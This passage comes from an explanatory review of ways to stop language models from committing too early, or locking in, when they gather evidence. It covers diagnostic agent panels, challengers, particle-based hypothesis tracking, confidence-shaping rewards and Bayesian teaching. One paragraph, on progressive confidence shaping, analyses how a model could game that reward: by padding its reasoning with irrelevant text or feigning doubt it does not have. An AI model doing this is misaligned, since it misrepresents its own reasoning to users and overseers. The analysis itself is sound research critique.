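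The policy causes delay, and it is hard to tell from these tests how much. In a separate comparison, a model instructed to ask when uncertain asked every time, and its rate of wrong commitments fell from 42.5% to zero. But every task was ambiguous by design, so a model that always asks would look perfect. Many ordinary requests are clear enough already, so always asking would annoy people.

Removing contradicted interpretations also makes more sense for instructions than for diagnoses. The user knows what the memo is for, so a clear reply can rule out a board meeting. A medical finding usually makes a disease less likely without excluding it. A model that deleted "heart attack" from its list after one normal ECG would be over-switching, and it could correct the mistake only if a later finding prompted it to add the disease back.

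### A panel of simulated doctors

MAI-DxO, the procedure that solved the hand-sanitizer case in SDBench, targets several failures at once. Nori and colleagues have a single language model play five doctors:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities and updates it after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that best distinguish between the leading diagnoses.
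- Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis, points out conflicting evidence and proposes tests that could prove it wrong.
- Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper ways to get the same information and opposes expensive tests that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis. Dr. Test-Chooser is meant to prevent confirming search, and Dr. Challenger is meant to prevent lock-in. Dr. Hypothesis should help against a narrow list, although three diagnoses are still few for a difficult case.

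The table compares o3 alone with three versions of the panel that also use o3.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels, then a final choice | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Without a budget, the panel was right in about ten more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, which is not a statistically significant difference. It cost 40% less, which is a significant difference. Using several panels raised accuracy significantly compared with o3 alone, but each additional correct diagnosis relative to one panel cost about $68,000. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, and weaker models gained most.

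In these results, the panel did not need more tests to reach its diagnoses. But adding a sentence about cost to the prompt for o3 alone might have produced some of the same savings. That prompt told the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, and did not mention cost, whereas the panel included Dr. Stewardship, whose whole job is to save money.

Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger with making the panel look for contrary evidence and change direction. They base this on the same reading of selected cases that the hand-sanitizer example comes from. The versions of MAI-DxO they compare differ in budget, allowed actions and number of panels. None removes only Dr. Challenger, so comparing them doesn't measure how much that role contributes.

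### Removing the challenger

Marozzo and Liò ran a test of this kind. Their SIA system interviews the user and examines the answers using an explicit list of causes. Before the system analyzes each answer, a challenger names an observation that would count against the leading cause. If the leading cause of the pump's fault is a permanent blockage, for instance, that observation could be that water flows normally once the pump has started. The challenger also writes follow-up questions that should distinguish the leading cause from its rivals.

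| Version of SIA | Final score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 79.2 |
| Without updating the weights of hypotheses | 78.5 |
| Without adding hypotheses later | 76.5 |
| Without follow-up questions | 75.0 |
| Without the challenger | 74.0 |

Removing the challenger lowered the score by 5.2 points, but Marozzo and Liò give no margin of error for this difference. The 95% interval for the complete system is 72.7 to 83.7, although a comparison on the same cases should be more precise than that range suggests. Removing the follow-up questions lowered the score by nearly as much, 4.2 points, so much of the challenger's value may come from the extra evidence its questions gather.

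Gemini 3.8 Flash played the investigator, the user and the scorer in this experiment. When GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5 replaced it as the investigator, SIA still beat a simpler method, by 6.2 and 7.7 points respectively. The simpler method lets the model reason and ask questions as it sees fit. It asked 3.7 questions on average, while SIA asked 5.2. Ten people who tried SIA on their own technical problems rated its time efficiency at 3.0 out of 5, compared with 4.8 for a direct answer, but they preferred SIA overall (4.5 to 3.0).

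*Thinking Like a Clinician* (Lv, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adversarial debate on 1,000 heart-disease cases from hospital records. When its system, DxChain, finds a diagnosis ambiguous, an "angel" argues for it, a "devil" looks for evidence against it, and a judge keeps, changes or discards it. With GPT-4.1-Mini, adding the debate lowered the accuracy of the main diagnosis from 86.7% to 86.3%, a loss of four cases. But it improved the complete list of the patient's conditions from 44.5 to 47.5 on a measure that penalizes both missing and extra diagnoses.

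SIA's challenger can request new information, while DxChain's debate mainly reinterprets what the system has already collected. That could explain why one helped with the main diagnosis and the other did not, but the two systems differ in many other ways. DxChain's debate also adds computing time, so it runs only on ambiguous diagnoses.

A different part of DxChain addresses lock-in more directly. Before each investigation, the model writes down what it expects to find, such as a high level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If the result conflicts strongly, the system must make a new plan. Adding the planning stage raised accuracy from 75.4% to 86.7%, but this stage also included specialist agents and information retrieval, and the system could draw on 500 other patients' cases, so it is unclear how much the written expectations contributed. Written expectations might also cause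 over-switching. Lv and colleagues give a normal ECG as an example of a result that conflicts with a heart attack, but some patients with heart attacks have normal ECGs.

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports a much larger effect from another way of challenging a diagnosis. Its system edits the evidence in a case and checks how the probability of each diagnosis shifts. Without these edits, accuracy fell from 43.3% to 23.3%, but the test had only 30 cases, so this was a drop from 13 correct diagnoses to 7.

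### Protecting a right diagnosis

A challenger argues against the leading diagnosis whether it is right or wrong, so the accuracy figures above do not separate the wrong diagnoses it corrected from the right ones it overturned. Marozzo and Liò tested SIA for a related risk by adding a user's plausible but wrong guess to ten problems. SIA's average score fell from 80 to 76, and it adopted the wrong guess in two of the ten. They did not test other methods with the same guesses, so it is unclear whether SIA resists them better than a simple prompt would.

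Another risk of panels is that a model may follow the majority. Fang and colleagues gave a Claude Sonnet model 50 of the ROUNDS cases with five clinicians who disagreed. Its accuracy was 62% when one of the five was right and 96% when four were. Agreement on a simulated panel deserves less weight than agreement among real doctors, because one model plays all the parts and tends to repeat its own mistakes.

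The experiment on convergence regression tested a way to keep a model from losing a correct diagnosis as evidence accumulates. It used a structured prompt, or scaffold, that made Claude Sonnet 4 account for its hypotheses at each stage.

| | Named the right diagnosis at some stage | Still had it at the end | Ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Scaffold | 80% | 80% | 40% |

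The loss in first-place rankings could be acceptable to a doctor who reads the whole list before ordering the next test, but not for a system that acts on the top answer. If the published scores cover only ten of the 50 cases for each prompt, as they seem to, every difference between the two rows is one or two patients. The scaffold could also make a model keep wrong hypotheses too long, which these percentages would not detect because they cover only the right ones.

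### Keeping the probabilities outside the model

In MAI-DxO, the language model itself estimates how likely each diagnosis is. Another approach uses a separate program for this, which keeps a small pool of hypotheses, called particles. The program weights, copies and replaces them using sequential Monte Carlo, a statistical method that approximates Bayes' rule. The language model writes and revises the hypotheses in plain English.

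Suppose such a program is trying to discover Wason's rule and has room for four particles. The triples 2-4-6 and 8-10-12 have both received a yes. The pool now contains two copies of "goes up by two", one of "all even" and one of "increasing", each with a weight of 0.25. The program then tries 1-2-3 and gets another yes. It updates the pool in three steps:

1. *Weight.* Only "increasing" predicted a yes. To allow for errors, the program gives a correct prediction a likelihood of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. Multiplying each weight by its likelihood and dividing by the total gives "increasing" a weight of 0.86 and each of the other three particles about 0.05.
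2. *Resample.* The program draws four new particles from the pool, with chances equal to their weights, and then makes the weights equal again. About nine times out of ten, at least three of the four will be copies of "increasing".
3. *Revise.* Identical copies are redundant, so the language model rewrites some of them, for example as "the last number is the largest". The program checks each new hypothesis against all the results so far.

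The program can also use the pool to choose the next test, which is a direct remedy for confirming search. It estimates how much each possible test would change the weights on average (the expected information gain) and picks the test with the highest value. For example, the triple 5-10-20 would get a yes under both "increasing" and "the last number is the largest", so testing it would not help decide between them. Testing 2-1-3 would, because it fits only the second rule.

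*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) tested a version of this method with GPT-4 Turbo. To save effort, this version revises only the worst-fitting hypotheses, before weighting them. One task was Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes from colored blocks to discover a hidden rule. After seven experiments, the player judges whether eight new scenes follow the rule, so guessing would get four right on average. The other task consisted of 20 puzzles based on the blicket test.

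| Method | Zendo scenes right (out of 8) | Blicket puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Language model by itself | 4.60 | 0% |
| All evidence at once, with revision | 6.18 | 15% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 6.55 | 35% |
| People | 5.26 | not tested |

The language model alone did little better than guessing. Most of the improvement on Zendo depended on assuming that rules have no exceptions, an assumption shared by both of the other computer methods in the table. When the researchers allowed for exceptions, sequential Monte Carlo scored only 5.35, and a method that used all the evidence at once scored 4.57. With strict rules, sequential updating added a small further gain. On the blicket puzzles, 35% and 15% are seven and three puzzles. The researchers also found that language models were good at proposing and revising hypotheses but did not consistently beat random guessing at proposing experiments.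 The gains therefore probably came more from how the program weighed rules against the evidence than from better experiments.

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, show why the weights matter. In one task, the program had to discover from examples that a number's label depends on whether the sum of its digits is even. When five separate runs of a simpler method voted equally, they averaged 67.2% accuracy, because runs with the wrong rule could outvote those with the right one. Sequential Monte Carlo reached 100% every time.

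They also tried a related method that uses a filter to prevent over-switching. If a revised hypothesis fits the latest examples worse than the old one, the program will probably reject it. The filter improved the score on the digit task by 22.2 percentage points. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it can cause a form of lock-in. A fairly good hypothesis may need to get worse before it can get better, and the filter blocks most of those changes.

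Their version of sequential Monte Carlo reduces this danger by discounting the evidence at first. Each hypothesis h gets a weight proportional to:

exp(log p(evidence | h) / β)

The number β falls from 10 to 1 during training. In the Wason example, the result for 1-2-3 favored "increasing" over each rival by 19 to 1. With β at 10, the ratio would be only about 1.3 to 1, so the rivals would probably stay in the pool for a while. However, learning is slower when the early evidence is good.

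A method that keeps a small pool of hypotheses can still commit to one too early. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* used sequential Monte Carlo to model how people guess a category from examples. People who see 30, 31 and 33 tend to infer "numbers around 30", and keep that guess even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the exception. The computer model showed the same order effects, which exact Bayesian updating would not. The researchers reduced the pool from 70 particles to 20 to model distracted people, who anchored more strongly. Once a hypothesis leaves the pool, it can return only if the language model proposes it again.

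Larger pools should therefore help, but they require more model calls. The filtered method of Zhang and colleagues calls a language model three times per particle at each step, so a pool of 20 particles would need 60 calls per step.

Applying these methods to diagnosis is harder because the program needs the likelihood of each finding under each disease. In Zendo, it can translate a rule into code and check what the rule predicts. No such code exists for most diseases, and the likelihoods that language models give can change with the order of the questions. Language models can still supply them in some settings. In a simulated shopping task in *Induction and Inquiry*, a model rated how well each product fitted a customer's answers, and a program picked the most informative question. This method found the customer's preferred product more often than ordinary prompts did.

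SIA does something similar for technical faults. A language model judges how well each answer fits each cause, and a program updates the weights. To avoid abrupt changes, Marozzo and Liò let a single answer shift the odds between two causes by a factor of at most two. This protects against over-switching, but it takes seven answers to shift the odds by a factor of 100, even when one answer should be enough. The weights are only a secondary input to SIA's final choice, and removing the updates lowered its score by 0.7 points.

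## Remedies that change training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely.

The simplest reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a supported conclusion. In the three-disease example, the first test raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.66. But training uses the rewards of individual attempts, which vary by chance much more than 0.06.

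Such rewards also seem to make models overconfident, which could lead them to stop gathering evidence too soon. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* found that rewarding correctness alone improved performance but produced extremely overconfident models. Training on example answers gave better calibration but smaller gains. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that outcome rewards often encourage overconfidence. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* describes a way to train models to give calibrated confidence estimates along with their answers.

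### Rewarding confidence that grows

Gai and colleagues linked early confidence to flawed reasoning, then used it as a training signal. Their method, progressive confidence shaping, builds on a common algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several attempts at the same question and gives each one an advantage, A, equal to its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely.

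Progressive confidence shaping cuts each attempt's reasoning at six evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and forces ten answers at each point. If c₁ to c₆ are the shares of these answers that are correct, the new advantage is:

A′ = A − η(0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

η sets the strength of the effect. If the shares rise from 0 through 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to 1, the advantage increases by 0.77η. The advantage doesn't change if the forced answers are right from the beginning, so early commitment to a right answer is at a disadvantage only relative to responses whose advantage increases. It also doesn't change if every forced answer is wrong, so the new term doesn't further discourage a model from settling on a wrong answer at once and keeping it.

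The table shows accuracy on the first try, in percent.

| Task | Model | Ordinary GRPO | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2 | 81.4 |
| Harder Countdown | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1 | 61.1 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5 | 72.6 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-4B | 73.9 | 76.8 |
| Science questions | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 77.5 |
| Hard mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2 | 35.1 |

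The 42-point gain on harder Countdown probably reflects the weakness of the ordinary training as much as the strength of the new method. The model with ordinary training solved 19.1% of puzzles in one try and only 24.0% in 128 tries, so it must have been repeating much the same attempts. Elsewhere the gains were between two and six points. On 30 problems from the AIME competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 43.3% within 64 tries, compared with 36.7% after ordinary training, a difference of two problems.

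The reasoning also improved on harder Countdown, where the share of attempts with a logical flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5% overall and from 23.5% to 9.2% among correct attempts.

To isolate the effect of discouraging early confidence, Gai and colleagues applied the extra term only to correct attempts, and accuracy on harder Countdown still rose by 24 points. However, the term gives a bonus to any correct attempt in which confidence rises, as it usually will on a hard puzzle, so this version also increased the reward for correct answers.

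Rewarding slow growth in confidence could teach a model to show doubt it doesn't have. Writing "I'm not sure" doesn't raise the bonus, because the bonus depends on forced answers rather than stated confidence, but delaying the real work does. Suppose a model solves a problem quickly, so that its forced answers are right 0%, 50%, 100%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the time, for a bonus of 0.65η. If it first fills half the space with irrelevant text, the percentages might become 0%, 0%, 0%, 50%, 100% and 100%, which would raise the bonus to 0.85η. A model could also argue for a wrong answer first and then reverse itself.

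Some results count against this worry. When a question came with a misleading hint, the trained 7-billion-parameter model mentioned the hint in 22.2% of AIME problems, up from 15.2% with ordinary training. This suggests somewhat more open reasoning, though the model still usually didn't mention the hint. A more direct test would check whether the model's confidence at each point matches how often it is right.

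All these tasks gave the model the complete question at the start, so they don't show whether the training helps when evidence arrives over several turns. The same is true of the mathematical reasoning that motivates *PACR* (2025), an earlier method that rewards steps for raising the probability of the correct answer.

### Cutting off a stalled attempt

Zou and colleagues trained agents that gather evidence over several turns. Suppose an agent asks three good questions, repeats itself for seven turns and then fails. The failure counts against all ten turns, so training may discourage the good questions too. Their method, T3, ends an attempt once the agent appears stuck, which keeps the useless turns out of the training data.

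Let Hₜ be the set of hypotheses still open at step t, and let d(Hₜ, Hₜ₊₁) measure how much the set shrinks by the next step. T3 stops the attempt at step t if:

d(H_τ, H_τ₊₁) ≤ Δ_min for every step τ from t − k to t − 1

The program stops after k steps in a row with too little progress. For the logic circuits, k is 3 and the progress threshold Δ_min is 0. For film preferences, where the program can't count the remaining hypotheses, it stops when the agent's estimate has moved away from the user's true preferences twice in a row.

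Zou and colleagues also offer a proof that a long, useless ending can turn the expected credit for an earlier good question negative. But the theorem's condition cannot be met, because it requires the estimated value of the agent's position to fall by more than 1 in total during the useless steps, while the proof assumes that this value always lies between 0 and 1. Their measurements support the weaker claim that useless endings lower the credit for earlier steps and that longer endings lower it more.

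The next table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent, with three standard training algorithms. The first figure in each pair is without T3 and the second is with it.

| Task | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuits | 12.5 | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Hidden number | 20.9 | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Film preferences | 23.7 | 42.0 → 49.0 | 51.7 → 52.3 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
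| Film recommendation | 27.7 | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

Like Gai and colleagues' method, T3 helped most where ordinary training had gone badly. Ordinary GRPO made the model worse at recommending films than it was before training, so most of T3's 20.7-point gain on that task only restored performance lost under GRPO.

Some of T3's benefit may come from shorter attempts rather than from detecting that an agent is stuck. Stopping circuit attempts at random, with a 10% chance at each step, raised PPO's success from 61.7% to 69.0%, nearly half of the gain from T3. A 50% chance at each step cut success to 13.2%.

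In the film task, T3 had access to the true preferences during training, which would not be available in a real application. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a rule that stops when the agent's estimate barely changes. Success at inferring preferences ranged from 44.3% to 50.7% depending on the threshold, about as good as the 49.0% with the original rule.

T3 helped Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters more than one with 3 billion, and it barely helped Llama-3.1-8B. Zou and colleagues suggest that weaker models get stuck so early that little useful material remains after the cut.

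T3 should discourage aimless questioning, but it could make lock-in harder to train away. An agent that has pursued a wrong hypothesis for several turns and is about to abandon it looks the same as one that never will. T3 cuts off both, which removes some of the examples from which a model could learn to recover.

### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Bayesian teaching gives a model a good strategy to copy, instead of letting it find its own as reinforcement learning does. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated travel agency. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It then learns which flight the customer preferred, and should work out what that customer cares about.

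With only 624 possible customers, a program called the Bayesian Assistant can apply Bayes' rule exactly. It starts with all 624 equally likely, updates their probabilities after each choice and recommends the flight that looks best on average. The language model learns to reproduce these recommendations by training on records of the conversations, which leave out the probabilities.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues trained other copies of the models on the flights that customers actually preferred. They then tested both versions on two tasks the models had not been trained on: recommending hotels and choosing products in a simulated web shop. The table gives the range of accuracy after five rounds for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

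| Task | Original models | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Web shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

The Bayesian Assistant was right 81% of the time on flights, compared with 33% for random choice. The original models hardly improved after the first round, while the trained models kept improving as they received more evidence.

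The models learned more from an assistant that is often wrong than from the right answers, because early in a conversation the right answer often depends on preferences the customer hasn't yet revealed. A model that copies it learns to make guesses that the evidence doesn't support. The assistant's recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far, so the model can learn how to get from the evidence to the recommendation.

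The skill transferred well to hotels, although that task has almost the same structure as flights. The shopping result is more impressive because the products are real and have written descriptions. But the advantage over training on correct answers was smaller on shopping, and only three points for Qwen.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on choices made by 500 people. The trained models again improved from round to round, but these choices were harder to predict because people did not always follow their stated preferences. The Bayesian Assistant treats each choice as a true reflection of the person's preferences, and the models trained on it outperformed it in this test.

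*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the trained models hold Bayesian beliefs. Gemma's answers matched the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after training on correct answers. Shuffling the first four rounds made no significant difference to either version, so neither showed the order effects found on other tasks in models without this training.

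The researchers could also read approximate beliefs about the customer from the network's middle layers. When they copied these beliefs from the Bayesian version into the other version, its agreement with the assistant rose, though not to the Bayesian version's level. This is evidence that the model uses its beliefs rather than just repeating a memorized style of answering. The model was still too decisive, putting more probability on its first choice than the assistant did.

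Bayesian teaching directly addresses belief updating, but the model must make a recommendation in every round and receives evidence regardless of what it does, so it doesn't learn when to wait or what to ask. Applying the method to diagnosis is also difficult unless the skill transfers from simpler tasks, because the likelihoods aren't known. Sequential Monte Carlo has the same limitation.

### Training a diagnostic agent

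In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained a model to state a hypothesis and choose tests. Their system, LA-CDM, uses one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in two roles. The hypothesis agent names the most likely disease and gives a confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads both and either orders a test or makes a diagnosis.

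Training alternates between three goals. The hypothesis agent learns to name the right disease from partial evidence, using the correct diagnoses as labels. Reinforcement learning trains its confidence. It also separately trains the decision agent, rewarding correct diagnoses and penalizing wrong ones and the cost of each test.

The confidence reward, before rescaling, is log(c) when the hypothesis is right and log(1 − c) when it is wrong, where c is the stated confidence as a fraction. If the hypothesis has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns −0.67 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.98 and stating 30% earns −0.87. This reward is a safer training target than slow growth in confidence because both overconfidence and underconfidence lower the average reward.

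The researchers used hospital records of 2,400 patients, each with appendicitis or one of three other abdominal diseases, and set some of the records aside for testing.

| | Accuracy, averaged over the four diseases | Average cost of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one role | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| Untrained, two roles | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| LA-CDM | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Trained, with all results supplied | 92.8% | $3,793 |

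The untrained model did ten points better in a single role, so asking it for an explicit hypothesis seems to have hurt, though the prompts may have differed in other ways. After training, the hypothesis agent helped, with accuracy at 82.3% with it and 78.5% without it when neither version was penalized for running tests. Training also reduced the hypothesis agent's calibration error from 0.069 to 0.037.

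LA-CDM may still stop too early, since a model given every test result was 11.5 points more accurate. The charge for tests explains little of this gap. Without the charge, LA-CDM spent $132 more per patient on tests but was only one point more accurate.

The task was also easier than ordinary diagnosis because the prompt listed the four possible diseases. The list of hypotheses therefore could not be too narrow, and the agent never had to keep a written record of more than one hypothesis. The records lack results for tests the doctors never ordered, so LA-CDM could learn to skip tests but not to find better ones.

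*Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu et al., 2025) avoids that limit by training a second model to generate plausible test results. The diagnostic agent, DiagAgent, is rewarded for a correct diagnosis, relevant tests and fewer turns. On cases from outside its training data, it diagnosed 63.8% correctly, compared with 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. But the model that generates the results is given the diagnosis, so its results may fit the disease more neatly than those of real patients. The reward for fewer turns could also encourage early answers if it is weighted too heavily.

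In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 32,681 examples of diagnostic work by other models. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on one benchmark and from 46% to 69% on 300 cases of rare diseases. GPT-5.4 scored 81% on the first and 82% on the second.

Before training, Hsu and colleagues filtered the examples with a medical knowledge graph, a network that links related diseases. They cut off each run after the last turn at which its leading diagnosis was at least as close to the truth as its first guess. This removes drift away from the truth, but it keeps the whole run when the model locks in a wrong diagnosis from the start, because the distance from the truth never changes.

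### Rewarding questions and abstention

Search agents usually train with rewards that give no credit for abstaining, which encourages guessing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead trains them with rewards that account for abstention.

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trains a model to judge whether a question contains enough information before solving it. The main part of its reward is:

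| | Answers correctly | Answers incorrectly | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough information | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Not enough information | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This still favors answering. Suppose a model thinks it has a 40% chance of having enough information, and a 90% chance of being right if it does. Answering earns 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 on average, while abstaining earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the model should answer even though it probably lacks the information it needs. At the same 90% accuracy, abstaining earns more only when the chance that information is missing exceeds about 66%.

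That may be acceptable for mathematics problems, where refusing a solvable question is annoying and a wrong answer is easy to discard. In a clinic, the table would need a penalty for wrong answers, though too large a penalty could make a model keep waiting even after it has all the evidence.

Abstaining by itself also gives the user little useful information. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore gives a model partial credit for abstaining on an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly identifying what is missing. It penalizes refusals on questions the model could have answered.

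*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) rewards a model most for asking about the missing information, less for a conditional answer, and still less for abstaining, and it penalizes unsupported assumptions. A conditional answer keeps more than one hypothesis open. In Lin and colleagues' memo example, the model could offer two versions, one that assumes the review is a board meeting and one that assumes it is a postmortem.

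These rewards mainly target early answering. Unless training also scores what a model does after it receives a reply, the model could learn to ask an excellent question and still stick to its first interpretation.

### Larger models and real patients

None of these studies trained a frontier model or tested its method in real patient care. Most used models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Qiu, Sha and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or models that already reason in words.

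The results with small models give little basis for predicting how larger ones would do. Gai and colleagues argue that their method helps larger models more, but on the science questions the gains were 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The 8-billion-parameter model also did worse than the 4-billion one after ordinary training, so it had more room to improve.

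Nearly all the methods also need a known right answer during training. Published cases and old hospital records supply one, but a recorded diagnosis can be wrong. If doctors settled on a wrong diagnosis too early and nobody noticed, training would reward the model for repeating their mistake.

*TrustMed-RL* (2026) simulates a clinic more completely than earlier work. Its agent makes 20 to 30 decisions per case, choosing among 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments, and it can hand the case to a human. The system checks each diagnosis against the evidence the agent had at the time, so a lucky guess need not count as a success.

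*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) uses simple, fully predictable simulators. These are less realistic than SDBench, but they let the researchers separately measure how training changes what an agent asks, when it stops and what it does next.
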